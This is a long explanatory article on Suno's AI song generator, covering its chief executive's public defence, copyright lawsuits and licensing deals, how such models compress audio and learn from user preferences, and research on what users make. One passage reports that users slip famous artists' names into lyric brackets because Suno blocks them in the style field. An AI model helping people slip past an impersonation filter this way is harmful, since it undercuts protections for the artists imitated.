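# Suno's chief executive and his defence of AI-generated music

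## The September 2026 interview and the dispute behind it

Suno is an American company whose AI turns a written request into a finished song, with vocals and lyrics. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, defended the company in an interview with Ben Sisario, who covers the music business for The New York Times. The interview appeared in Spanish on 12 September as Infobae's *Tengo una visión del futuro* (2026), three days after Suno released v6, its first models built in partnership with record companies. The English original seems to have run on the day of the release, because a Russian news agency's summary published that afternoon, ПРАЙМ's *Suno перезапускает ИИ-музыку, заключив сделку с Warner* (2026), credited The New York Times with a quotation that also appears in the Infobae text.

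Infobae's Spanish title means "I have a vision of the future". It presumably translates something Shulman said in English, so little can be inferred from its exact wording.

At the time of the interview, two of the world's three largest record companies were suing Suno. A week before the launch, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians had also sued the company, accusing it of imitating their voices and styles without permission. Suno called the musicians' claims baseless. In ПРАЙМ's rendering, Shulman said there might be plenty of noise outside, but it would not keep the company from what it wanted to achieve.

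### The company and its numbers

Shulman and three colleagues founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. All four played music as a hobby, and Shulman had spent years in bands in New York City, according to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. They first meant to build AI for navigating and analysing music libraries, but changed course after they became absorbed in an after-hours experiment in generating music.

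Most of the figures on Suno's size come from the company itself. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports more than 100 million users to date and, as of February 2026, more than 2 million paying subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year). Investors put in $250 million in November 2025, at a valuation of $2.45 billion. Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) reports a further investment of more than $400 million in June 2026, at over twice that valuation.

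The user figure is the least certain of these. Axios reports that 100 million people "used" Suno, and Infobae reports that 100 million created songs with it. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* reports that 100 million accessed at least the free version. These descriptions differ because someone can open the app without making a song. A cumulative total also doesn't show how many people make music with Suno in a given month.

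The subscriber count is better evidence of demand because subscribers pay. If subscriptions bring in nearly all the revenue, each subscriber pays about $150 a year. The June valuation is roughly 18 times the February revenue figure, which makes sense only if investors expect much more growth and expect the lawsuits not to prevent it.

### Two things called a model

In Infobae's headline, Shulman defends his "modelo de IA musical" (AI music model), which in Spanish or English could mean a generative model or a business model. A generative music model is a program that has learned patterns from many recordings and produces new audio in response to a request. A business model is how a company makes money, including where it gets its material, whom it charges and whom it pays. Shulman was defending both. It helps to consider them separately, because a superb music generator could rest on unlawful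 copying, and working musicians could end up worse off even if the company were fully licensed.

Suno charges people to make music rather than to listen to it, as streaming services do. Shulman explained the appeal of this model in January 2025 on The Twenty Minute VC (20VC), a venture capital podcast, in remarks that Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025) reported. He argued that the video game industry is much bigger than the music industry and that players give games their full attention, whereas people put music on in the background. "I want to make music more like a video game," he said. He added that makers of AI video had asked Suno for background music and that he always refused them, because being a soundtrack does not make music more valuable.

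The other part of Suno's business model was to build first and seek licences later. One of its investors told Rolling Stone, in a remark that Complete Music Update repeats, that he probably would not have invested if Suno had already had deals with the labels. v6 changes both parts of the model. Suno trained it on licensed Warner recordings and data from Suno's users, and has agreed to share revenue with the companies that own the music.

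### Who owns a song, and what a licence does

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the music and words, and the other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance. A singer who records someone else's song makes a new sound recording but gains no rights in the composition.

Different companies usually handle compositions and recordings. Songwriters work with music publishers, which license compositions and collect the money. Performers sign with record labels, which pay for and market recordings, and in return commonly own them or control them for many years. The major labels are Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, and each also has a large publishing arm.

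A licence is permission to use a work in a stated way, normally for a price. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes the music trade of the past century as based on the simple idea that anyone who wants to use another person's work asks and pays. A film-maker who wants a well-known recording in a scene needs one licence for the recording and another for the composition. A producer who samples a few seconds of an old record generally needs both.

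A licence from Warner covers only what Warner controls, so it does not permit Suno to use a Universal recording. The rights holder grants the licence and may not be the performer, so licensed music may not have the performer's agreement. On 20VC, Shulman imagined the singer Ariana Grande offering fans an AI model of her own music, but conceded that artists "might not even be allowed to do that", depending on their contracts.

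The three major labels sued Suno together in June 2024 for copying their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a licensing partner, but Universal and Sony have not settled. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Suno asked the court to put on hold a further label suit over more than 60,000 recordings. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported on 30 November that a judge had refused to dismiss Isbell's case and that The Chicks and 15 other artists had joined it.

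### What Shulman claims

Across the September interview and his other public statements, Shulman's defence comes down to four claims.

- **Creating feels good.** People feel very good when they are being creative, he told Sisario, and Suno exists to give them that feeling. His launch-day statement, quoted in Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, speaks of letting more people "experience the joy of making music".
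- **More makers enlarge music.** On 20VC he accused the music business of a "fixed pie mentality", in which everyone fights over a set sum of money. He wants a bigger industry with far more people taking part.
- **AI is a tool like earlier ones.** He told the Guardian in January 2026 that technology "pushes music forward", as MusicRadar's *We’re the Ozempic of the music industry* reports, and that it is how new people get discovered and new genres get invented.
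- **Licensed models can benefit artists.** In a post on Suno's blog the day before the v6 launch, Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, promised artists products they can choose to join, with new ways to work with fans "and get paid for their work".

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Subscriptions renewed month after month are at least some evidence that users enjoy creating songs on Suno. Whether artists benefit depends on the financial terms, which Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, declined to give Axios. The claim about a growing pie involves both users and money. Millions of new people could take up making music as a pastime without professional musicians earning any more, and Shulman doesn't distinguish between the two when he talks of a more vibrant industry.

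How Suno compares with earlier tools depends heavily on which technology one picks. Scientific American chose the player piano, which made music in homes where nobody could play. Sisario's article places the dispute in a series that includes Napster, YouTube and TikTok. Napster, the file-sharing service of 1999, distributed existing recordings without paying for them and did not help anyone play or compose. The labels shut it down in court before the industry built its own licensed services. Shulman would like Suno to be grouped with instruments and studio equipment, but the labels see it as another Napster.

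### What the labels, the artists and Warner answer

Sisario writes that the major labels suing Suno see it as a pirate company that breaks copyright law on a huge scale. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body that coordinated the 2024 suit, said that services like Suno "copy an artist's life's work and exploit it for their own profit". Suno does not deny that its earlier models were trained on copyrighted music. In court it argues that this was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. On 20VC Shulman called such training "stock standard" and said that every AI company does it, which may well be true but is not a defence by itself.

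Despite the lawsuits, Universal, at least, objects to the terms and the lack of permission more than to AI-generated music itself. By February 2026 it had signed a licensing agreement with Udio, Suno's closest rival, as WBUR (2026) reported, and Sony was the only major label that had settled with neither company. In May Universal made a deal with Spotify that lets subscribers generate covers and remixes of songs by some of its artists.

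Sisario reports that a growing number of artists also fear that a flood of generic, low-quality songs will bury their work. Licensing the training music wouldn't resolve that fear, because a fully licensed generator can produce just as many songs as an unlicensed one. Shulman came close to conceding the point on 20VC. Asked whether a greater supply would cheapen music, he said that AI might lower "the average value of any given piece of content" while raising the value of music to society and to each person. That may be good for listeners and hobbyists, but people who earn a living from particular pieces of content would lose out.

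Artists are divided over Suno. According to Reuters, more than 1,800 independent artists support class actions against Suno and Udio. Singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos before finishing the songs with producers, and he lets fans remix his music there.

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, argues in Sisario's article that a company that joins early gets a say in what happens, while the others watch and file lawsuits. Asked in Semafor's *Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl on AI, streaming power* (2026) why Warner had made a deal that its two rivals would not, he said, "In my opinion, you embrace it," which became a headline in the trade press. He told Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) that the agreement begins a new and growing source of income for artists and songwriters. He and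 Shulman say nearly the same thing here, that people will pay to make music as well as to hear it.

There is some evidence that others found this persuasive. Kyncl's position was isolated in his part of the business until August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal, as UMG and Sony press on*. Then BMG, a German music company, signed with Suno. In September so did Believe, a French company that distributes independent artists' recordings and owns TuneCore, a service for musicians who release their own work. Believe's deal is the more striking of the two because in April the company had blocked songs made with Suno from distribution.

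But Kyncl is hardly neutral. Music Business Worldwide has also heard that Warner took shares in Suno as part of the settlement. If it did, Warner gains from Suno's growth whether or not its artists do.

His argument also depends on the outcome of cases that no judge has decided. If the courts hold that Suno's training was fair use, Universal and Sony will have less to bargain with, while Warner will already have its terms in writing. If Suno loses, the companies that held out can ask for much more than Warner did. Warner's decision to sign therefore reflects how it judged those odds, and perhaps how much it wanted the money sooner, but it is weak evidence of whether Suno had behaved lawfully.

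### How his public case changed

Shulman now regrets his best-known remark. On 20VC in January 2025 he said that making music is "not really enjoyable", and that most people "don’t enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". He was talking about barriers to making music, and thought the long practice needed to master an instrument or production software kept most people out. He then predicted that taste would count for more and more in art and that "skill is going to matter a lot less".

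The remark angered musicians, and the context only partly excuses it. In *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable*, Ge Wang, who teaches music at Stanford, called it misleading but "partially based on truth". Wang objected to the assumption that AI is there only to save labour, which Wang thinks misunderstands why people create. Shulman had treated the hours of practice as a burden to be endured for the finished song, but many players value the practice itself, including the frustrating stretches.

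Shulman's milder remarks on the same podcast drew less attention. He said he hoped to avoid a future in which an app streams endless music tailored to a single listener, which he called "extremely antisocial". He also said that most of the artists he talks to use and love Suno, but admitted that they were a biased sample.

A year later, he made the point about artists more boldly to the Guardian. He said Suno is the Ozempic of the music industry because, like the weight-loss drug, "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". The claim is hard to check, because if artists don't talk about using Suno, outsiders can't easily tell how many do. His other comments, about discovery and new genres, presented AI as one more step in the history of musical technology.

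Suno's chief executive took back the wording of his earlier remark in an interview with Billboard. The AI Musicpreneur, a blog for musicians who use AI, dates the interview to March 2026. "I really wish I had chosen different words," he said, adding that he has a lot of respect for music. According to Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans*, he did not return to the substance of the remark and went on to discuss his plans for the service.

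In the September interview, he said that people feel very good when they are creative. That is compatible with everything he said on 20VC, since Suno has always offered the pleasure of having a song without the years of practice. He has dropped the part of his argument about other people's experience, which musicians were in a position to tell him was wrong, and kept the claim about Suno's own users.

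His position on permission has moved further, though less than the launch publicity might suggest. In January 2025 he was already saying that it was silly to spend investors' money on lawyers when the two sides could work together, and the Ariana Grande model he imagined was one she would choose to offer. By September 2026 he could point to contracts with Warner, BMG and Believe. He had not apologised for training the earlier models on copyrighted recordings, and Suno still maintains in court that it needed no permission to do so.

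## How Suno turns a request into a song

Suno has published no technical report on its song generators. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists every version from v3 to v6 under "undisclosed architecture", and Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models* reports that chief product officer Jack Brody declined to say how v6 works. Most of what outsiders know comes from Shulman, who has talked about the technology on several podcasts. Researchers have published the designs of other song generators, which show how one could build the kind of system he describes, but not whether Suno built it the same way.

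### From a request to lyrics and cues

In Sequoia Capital's *Suno’s Mikey Shulman*, an interview that predates v6, Sonya Huang asked Shulman what happens when someone types a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. He said that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, write the lyrics. They have only "road trip" to work from, so the first attempt will probably miss what the user had in mind, and the user can try again. Suno also expands "1990s hip-hop" into a fuller set of cues about genre and style. The audio model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound.

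During a live demonstration on Latent Space's *Making Transformers Sing* in early 2024, one of the hosts asked for a country song about a shortage of computer chips. The other noticed the word "upbeat" in the description, although nobody had typed it, and Shulman confirmed that Suno adds such terms. He also typed a cue for a beat drop into the lyrics of a house track, and forgot to remove it when he reused the lyrics for a country rock song. He thought he could hear some electronic music in the result, but admitted he might be reading too much into it.

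A filter also checks requests. When Shulman asked for "Chicago blues", the system rejected it, apparently because Chicago is also the name of a band and Suno tries to prevent impersonation. He settled for "Midwestern".

According to Shulman, Suno's audio model has no built-in concept of voices or instruments and produces everything together as one sound, rather than writing a bass line, adding drums and then bringing in a rapper. He argues that building in musical knowledge would limit the results, because a model restricted to the twelve tones of Western music could never produce anything else. Suno therefore treats a song as a sound wave, and the model learns notes, instruments and singing from examples. This approach is less restrictive but makes the task much harder.

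### Compressing the sound

A digital recording is a list of measurements, called samples, of a sound wave. At 48,000 samples a second, the rate Shulman mentions, a three-minute song has 8.64 million samples per channel, and stereo doubles that. Its lyrics might contain a few hundred words.

*Neural audio codecs*, from the AI research lab Kyutai, describes a model that predicts raw audio samples one at a time. The model had a memory of 2,048 samples, which covers 128 milliseconds at the lab's rate of 16,000 samples a second, less than the length of a word. The output resembled speech, but nobody could make out a word and the voice kept changing. Ten seconds of it took 30 minutes to generate on a high-end AI chip. At a higher rate of 48,000 samples a second, the same memory would cover 43 milliseconds, while a single beat of a hip-hop track at 90 beats a minute lasts 667 milliseconds.

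The usual solution is a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress and restore audio. An encoder cuts the recording into short frames and describes each with a few codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. The generator then only has to produce plausible codes, which researchers call tokens.

Many codecs find the codes in stages, with each stage correcting the error left by the one before. Suppose the value to store is 7.3. A first table offers 0, 5 and 10, and the nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second table runs from -2 to 2 in whole steps, and its nearest entry, 2, leaves 0.3. A third table in steps of a quarter supplies 0.25. The three codes give 7.25, an error of 0.05. A real codec does the same with a list of numbers for each frame. MusicGen, an open instrumental generator from 2023, uses four tables of 2,048 entries each, so its codec's 8,192 stored entries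 can be combined in about 17.6 trillion ways.

A codec with 50 frames a second and 8 codes a frame, for example, would need 50 × 8 × 180 = 72,000 tokens for three minutes of music, 1/120 of the number of samples in one audio channel. These figures are illustrative, as Suno has not disclosed its own. Some published systems compress much further. Qwen-Music, a large song generator from 2026, first generates only 25 tokens a second, which carry the words and the melody, and a second model then adds the finer detail.

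| Representation | Values per second | Values in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio, one channel | 48,000 | 8,640,000 |
| Illustrative codec (8 codes a frame) | 400 | 72,000 |
| MusicGen's codec (4 codes a frame) | 200 | 36,000 |
| Qwen-Music's first-stage tokens | 25 | 4,500 |

Compression also explains why Suno generates music at all. Shulman told Huang that the founders first planned to analyse music rather than generate it, because they calculated that good generated music was "a couple of orders of magnitude" out of reach. Then they found a way to compress audio very efficiently. The illustrative codec's reduction of about a hundredfold is roughly the size of the gap he describes.

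It is hard to tell how much of that breakthrough is Suno's own. On Latent Space, Shulman called the method of turning audio into tokens the company's main "secret sauce", but said it was at least similar to what open-source projects did. For the rest, Suno borrowed heavily from published work on text models.

Compression limits what Suno can generate, because the generator can never produce a sound that the codec's decoder cannot rebuild. The range of music in the training data limits it too. Shulman therefore overstated users' freedom when he told Huang that they are now limited only by what they can describe and imagine.

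### Predicting forward or refining noise

Suno's generator was autoregressive, at least in its earlier versions. An autoregressive model produces a song in playing order, predicting each token from the tokens before it. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the lyrics, the style cues and everything generated so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Written out, the probability of a whole song z given a request c is

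p(z | c) = p(z1 | c) × p(z2 | z1, c) × p(z3 | z1, z2, c) × …

Each step involves a random draw, so the same request gives a different song every time. *SongGen* (2025) describes an open system that works this way from start to finish. A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, predicts the audio tokens, using cross-attention to take in the relevant parts of the lyrics and description for each prediction. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into a song.

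A model can generate the illustrative codec's 72,000 tokens in far fewer than 72,000 steps. MusicGen staggers its predictions so that each step yields one code from every table, with each table one frame behind the last. For three minutes of music and eight tables, this takes 9,000 + 8 - 1 = 9,007 steps, with a small loss of quality. To play the song while still generating it, a service must manage about 50 steps a second.

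A diffusion model works on the whole excerpt at once. In training, engineers mix a compressed recording with random noise in known proportions, and the network learns to predict the noise. In the standard notation, the mixture is h_t = α_t h_0 + σ_t ε, where h_0 is the recording, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set their proportions. To make new music, the system starts from pure noise, estimates which part to remove, removes a little of it and repeats. A longer song does not require more steps, but each step takes more computation.

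Suno chose autoregression because it wanted whole songs. Shulman told Huang that most early systems made clips of 10 or 12 seconds, whereas a song tells a story and lasts about three minutes. The company accepted worse sound in exchange, and he recalled that the audio was so bad that anyone could recognise a Suno song within a second. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), he said that autoregression might make beautiful music that sounds badly recorded, while diffusion makes great-sounding elevator music. He called this a cartoon version of the difference and added that the theory behind it was not well developed.

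This is a plausible explanation of what a start-up did in its first years, but it no longer holds up well as a general rule about the two methods. DiffRhythm, an open system from 2025, uses a close relative of diffusion called flow matching and takes only seconds to make songs of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite only one comparison that kept the data and the architecture the same, and neither method was clearly better in it.

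Several recent systems use an autoregressive model to plan the whole song and a diffusion or flow model to turn the plan into detailed audio. The second model trains on clean plans taken from real recordings, but in use it receives the first model's imperfect plans, and the sound suffers unless developers prepare it for them. Suno may have moved to this design. Its audio has become much cleaner since the early versions, which a diffusion stage could explain, but so could a better codec or better training data.

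These newer systems also weaken Shulman's case against building musical knowledge into a model. *YuE* (2025) describes an open model that makes songs of up to five minutes and, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, predicts the vocals and the accompaniment as separate tracks. Qwen-Music writes a melody before producing the song, and its developers report that it matched the best closed commercial systems in blind tests with experts. Shulman is probably right that a model confined to twelve fixed notes would be worse. But a melody plan doesn't limit the final sound to those notes, and it seems to help, or at least not to hurt.

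### Learning from users' choices

Learning to predict audio teaches a model what music tends to sound like, but not which of two songs people would rather hear, so Suno relies on its users for that. It makes two versions of a song and uses the user's choice between them as preference data. Shulman told Amplify Partners that a person may prefer one of two songs even when the model rates them as equal, and such choices help steer the models towards human taste.

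The standard way to learn from such choices gives each song a score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one song to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

When two versions have equal scores, the formula predicts that half of listeners will prefer each one. If 60% of listeners prefer version A of the road-trip song to version B, then exp(rA - rB) must equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Because gaps add up, if version B beats a third version, C, by the same margin, the formula predicts that 69% of listeners will prefer A to C. Suno has not said that it uses this formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, but much of the published work is based on it.

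The scores come from a network that learns from many thousands of choices. When a user picks A over B, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. If the network had given A a 50% chance of being picked, the adjustment is five times as large as if it had given A a 90% chance.

Developers then adjust the song generator to make high-scoring music more likely. Shulman says Suno does this with reinforcement learning. Developers using this method usually subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its original behaviour, because a generator trained on the score alone may produce odd sounds that score well but that nobody likes. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate scoring network and makes the chosen song more probable relative to the rejected one.

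Modrzejewski and colleagues found some form of preference training in 11 of the 25 song systems first released in 2025 and 2026. One of them, *LeVo 2* (2026), goes through two rounds of it after supervised training. Preference training suits songs because listeners easily notice a garbled lyric or a dull tune, while engineers struggle to define either in a formula.

A single score, though, can represent only average taste. If half of Suno's users love a song and the other half equally prefer its rival, the two songs get the same score, and the model learns nothing about either group. Huang suggested that music companies can rely more heavily on preference data than chatbot makers, who worry about training their models to flatter people. Shulman agreed without reservation, perhaps too quickly. According to Roo Knows, a newsletter that sells Suno prompts, Brody has since said that the model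 overfits to what people enjoy on average, which pulls its output towards pop. Suno's answer is v6-wild, which it tunes less closely to average preference. Published research also shows that preference training can reduce the variety of a model's output.

Shulman also conceded to Huang that when Suno measures a 10% or 15% preference for one model over another, those figures don't correlate all that well with how much people use the new model after its release, though he claimed in the same interview that preference data gives Suno a tremendous edge. Both claims can be true, because a choice between two songs shows which one sounds better to that user, whereas people may use a service more because it is quick or lets them fix a bad line. But a win in Suno's own listening tests would be weak evidence that users will take to v6.

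### Whether scale matters

Huang asked how much of Suno's improvement came from more computing power and data, and how much from new research. "Music is really not a scale problem," Shulman replied. He argued that LLM developers have benchmarks with right answers, on which larger models reliably score higher, but music has no right answers. He said Suno's models are pretty small, which also gets songs to users sooner.

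In early 2024 he had put it differently, saying on Latent Space that Suno's models improved with size much as text models do and that "bigger is usually better". He doubted that Suno would ever build a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mainly because Suno had to generate music as fast as people listen to it. So Suno's models are small partly for speed, not only because size brings little benefit.

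Published systems support Shulman on model size but not on data. Qwen-Music's planner has 3 billion parameters, and another open system, Jam, makes full songs with a small flow-matching model. But Qwen-Music trained on more than five million hours of audio, whereas *SongGen* used about 2,000 hours and makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Those systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. Shulman talked about model size and the lack of benchmarks, but didn't say how many recordings a good model needs, which matters a good deal because the recordings are the subject of lawsuits.

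### What v6 adds

Before Suno opened to the public, its models made 12.5-second clips whose vocals did not always match the given lyrics. According to Contrary Research, v4 brought more expressive vocals in November 2024, v4.5 extended songs to eight minutes in May 2025, and v5 improved song structure that September and could keep a voice or instrument consistent across songs.

The main advance in v6 is that users have more control over the song. Shulman (2026) gives examples in *Introducing v6*. A user who dislikes the chorus of the road-trip song can ask for a gospel choir there and keep everything else, or change one word of the lyrics without rebuilding the song. Users can also combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another, or isolate a guitar riff at a given moment and build a new beat around it. They can start from an image, a video or a voice memo. Brody told Axios that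 the new models follow detailed instructions better, and Engadget reports that users can hear a song within seconds of writing a request.

Roo Knows reports that Suno's editing software, Studio 2.0, could already split a song into its separate parts in August, a month before v6. Users can now do with a plain sentence what previously took several tools.

The editing features reveal little about how v6 generates music. A model that works strictly from the start of a song to the end has trouble replacing a chorus, because the new chorus has to lead into a verse that already exists. Diffusion models and models that learn to fill gaps can use the music on both sides. But researchers have also trained autoregressive song generators to edit single sections, so Suno may still use its original method.

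Brody told Music Business Worldwide, in *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, that Suno trained v6 entirely from scratch. The company still used what it had learned about users' preferences from the earlier models, which the labels object to. This is technically easy because records of which songs people preferred can be used to train a scoring network for any later generator.

It is unclear whether v6 sounds better than its predecessor, v5.5. DataNorth's *Suno launches v6, v6-wild and v6-mini* notes that Suno published no benchmark scores, listening tests or parameter counts for any of the three models. The only independent trial that Roo Knows found on launch day came from a Japanese reviewer, who could not clearly tell v6 from v5.5. The reviewer thought v6-mini was surprisingly good for a free model, but found about half of the v6-wild songs broken and unusable. This is one person's impression,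 reported second-hand. Telling a 55–45 preference from chance would take at least 400 or so blind comparisons, and nobody appears to have published a test of that size.

### Where generation still fails

Vocals have been a persistent weakness. The Verge's *Suno's upgraded AI music generator is technically impressive, but still soulless* found that v5 had cleaner mixes than earlier versions, but that its singing had constant reverb, stacked harmonies and inhumanly perfect pitch, even when the reviewer told the model to avoid them. Suno says v6 follows instructions better, which responds to this sort of complaint, but the claim needs testing on the same requests.

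Listeners can still recognise some AI-generated songs by their sound. On Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, journalist Kristin Robinson described a slight scratchiness in such songs that is easy to miss on a phone speaker. Compression is a likely cause, because heavily compressed audio tends to lose high frequencies and stereo detail when the decoder rebuilds it, but Robinson was not diagnosing any particular model.

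Song generators also sometimes sing words that aren't in the lyrics, often enough that researchers now collect preference data to stop it. Quality varies by genre. Shulman told Huang that Suno was very good at country and pop, perhaps because they are more formulaic. In the genres where it is weaker, he said, it makes a lot of bad music, but a user who keeps trying will find something amazing. If so, much of the skill in those genres is in choosing among the results.

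Some edits are hard to put into words. Brody's example, according to Roo Knows, is trimming a clip at a precise point on the third downbeat, which takes a second with a mouse but is painful to type. Suno has kept the manual controls in Studio for that reason.

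## What people do with Suno, and whether it is creative work

Shulman's central claim is that Suno exists to let people feel creative, which he argued most fully in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that 90% of Suno's users make something on any given day, mostly because being creative is fun and fulfilling, not because they want to take the result elsewhere. He calls this "creative entertainment" and compares it to cooking at home, which people do even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal, because they enjoy cooking and eating what they made.

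Suno's chief executive had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before the interview, and he readily admitted that almost nobody else would want to hear them. This is a good answer to people who dismiss generated songs as low-quality, because a parent's song for a child doesn't have to compete with anything. But the argument depends on why people use Suno and how much of the making they do themselves. The cooking comparison assumes that they do a substantial part of it.

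### The company's figures

The 90% figure comes from Suno alone, and Shulman didn't say how many daily users there are or what counts as making something. A high share is also unsurprising for an app built around generating songs. The figure does suggest that people use Suno differently from Spotify, but it doesn't measure whether they enjoy it, and it leaves out everyone who tried it and stopped. The claim that users don't take their songs elsewhere matters more to Shulman's argument, but he gave no number for it.

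Other figures have the same origin. Billboard, introducing an interview with Shulman, put Suno's output at 7 million songs a day. TBPN Digest's *AI music is 'come for the gimmick, stay for the joy'* (2025), a summary of another interview, reports that professionals are a single-digit percentage of users and bring in revenue at about the same rate as everyone else. The venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, which invested in Suno's June 2026 round, repeats the "creative entertainment" argument in *Suno*. It adds that Suno has arguably helped more non-musicians finish a song than all earlier technologies combined, but gives no data.

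Some users do want to take their songs elsewhere. WBUR reported that frustrated users left Udio in large numbers when it settled with Universal and blocked downloads. But they may only have wanted to keep the songs on their phones or play them at a family party, and Shulman's "elsewhere" covers both this kind of private use and selling the songs.

Other users seem to make songs only for themselves. O'Brien's Verge article *Nobody wants to tell me why they only listen to their own* describes people on Suno's Reddit forum who listen almost exclusively to songs they generated. This habit fits the cooking comparison well, but it fits less well with Shulman's hope of making music more social, and it comes close to the endless personal stream he called "extremely antisocial" on 20VC. Forum posts can't show how common it is.

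### What users make

The best independent evidence on how people use Suno comes from a publicly funded group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) collected 101,953 songs that users published between May and October 2024, 81,434 from Suno and the rest from Udio, for *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*. According to the journal version, *Data‑Driven Analysis of Text‑Conditioning in AI‑Generated Music* (2026), 60,342 people made the songs, an average of 1.7 each.

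The researchers analysed the text attached to each song rather than the sound. Software converted each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and then grouped similar texts into clusters. The team checked the clusters by hand and named them.

The 42,163 English lyrics formed 190 clusters. Love was the biggest theme, with separate clusters for breakups, distance, apologies and unrequited love. The largest single cluster held 854 worship songs, mostly Christian and Muslim. Others dealt with birthdays, Christmas, mothers, fathers, cats, capybaras, Mondays, rent and washing the dishes. Some songs were about video games or the 2024 American election. About as many songs praised AI as attacked it.

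Much of this looks like what Shulman describes. Few people who generate a song about washing the dishes are likely to be hoping for royalties. But the software could not assign 25,794 of the lyrics (61%) to a cluster, although the researchers found that many of them resembled existing clusters. Some of the personal songs may also be less personal than they seem. The researchers suspect that an outside service automatically produced one group of prompts, which followed a fixed pattern of theme, dedicatee, mood and genre, sometimes with a blank left unfilled.

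The sample also contains only published songs. People who make music purely for their own pleasure have less reason to publish it, so the study probably understates private use. The study also describes users of models that Suno has since replaced several times.

The study's data on lyrics support Shulman's case better than his own 90% figure does. When Suno's software writes the lyrics, the song's record includes the description it worked from. Only 20,589 of the 81,434 Suno songs, about 25%, had such a description, and about another 15% were instrumentals. If the records are reliable, users typed or pasted in the words of at least 60% of the published Suno songs.

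Users did not necessarily write these lyrics themselves. The collection includes settings of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Raven*, apparently from a challenge among users, and many versions of the sea shanty "The Wellerman". A few lyrics consist of a chatbot's apology for being unable to help, which a person or program submitted to Suno without reading it. Even so, most published songs don't seem to have been made the way people usually imagine, by typing one sentence and accepting whatever comes back.

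Many users also put instructions in square brackets among the lyrics. Most of these mark a verse or chorus, but some specify chord progressions, instruments or a guitar solo. The model tends to ignore long strings of instructions or sing them aloud. Some users put the names of famous artists in the brackets because Suno blocks them in the box for musical style.

### How much of a prompt reaches the song

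The typical prompt in the KTH collection was about 80 characters long. In *From Prompting to Describing*, Park and Arthur (2026) tested how much of a prompt a listener can recover from the music. They took 200 prompts from the collection and played the first 32 seconds of each resulting song to 148 people, 70 English speakers and 78 Korean speakers. The listeners described what they heard, and the researchers compared the English descriptions with the prompts. They used Udio because Suno rewrites prompts so heavily that the user's words are hard to trace.

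Listeners' descriptions matched the prompts best on genre. When a prompt included the word "country", at least one listener used the same word for 74% of the songs, and for "rock" the figure was 36%. Prompt words such as "upbeat" and "love" rarely appeared in the descriptions. Story and scene made up 45% of the words in the quarter of prompts that matched their descriptions worst, compared with 17% in the quarter that matched best. Of the best-matching prompts, 70% named instruments, compared with 18% of the worst-matching.

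So a person who asks for a song about a lonely drive home chooses the genre, and the model determines most of the rest of the music. The experiment may exaggerate the gap, though. Park and Arthur asked people to describe the music well enough to tell it from similar pieces, which favours describing instruments over plot. The 32-second clips may also have cut short lyrics that tell a story. A Suno user who supplies the lyrics controls the story completely, even with little control over the tune.

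### Enjoyment, effort and ownership

No published experiment seems to have tested Shulman's claim by measuring how satisfied Suno's users are with what they make. Researchers have instead studied musicians, usually in small numbers and with tools other than Suno. Most of these studies found that musicians want to do the creative work themselves.

In *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025), musicians tried a tool that produces variations on music they supply. They mostly regarded the finished songs as their own, citing the effort they had put in. One said they would "genuinely feel bad" passing AI work off as theirs. *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) reports that musicians wanted full control over final decisions and were less interested in automation.

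Songwriters can be just as protective of individual words. *MultiVerse* (2026) describes a system that adapts an artist's lyrics to an audience. One participant said that changing a single word made a song feel slightly off, and some artists felt that larger changes made the result no longer theirs. But another participant, an AI engineer who already made music with AI, claimed full ownership and regarded the software as a tool.

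Studies of other creative fields have also found people reluctant to let AI take the lead, according to *Exploring the Needs*. That makes the pattern more believable, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds for Suno's typical customer, because all these people already had a craft. They compared the AI's contribution with what they could have done alone, whereas someone who can't play or sing compares it with having no song. The studies are good evidence that trained musicians won't find Suno fulfilling unless it leaves them work to do, but they provide little evidence about Shulman and his five-year-old.

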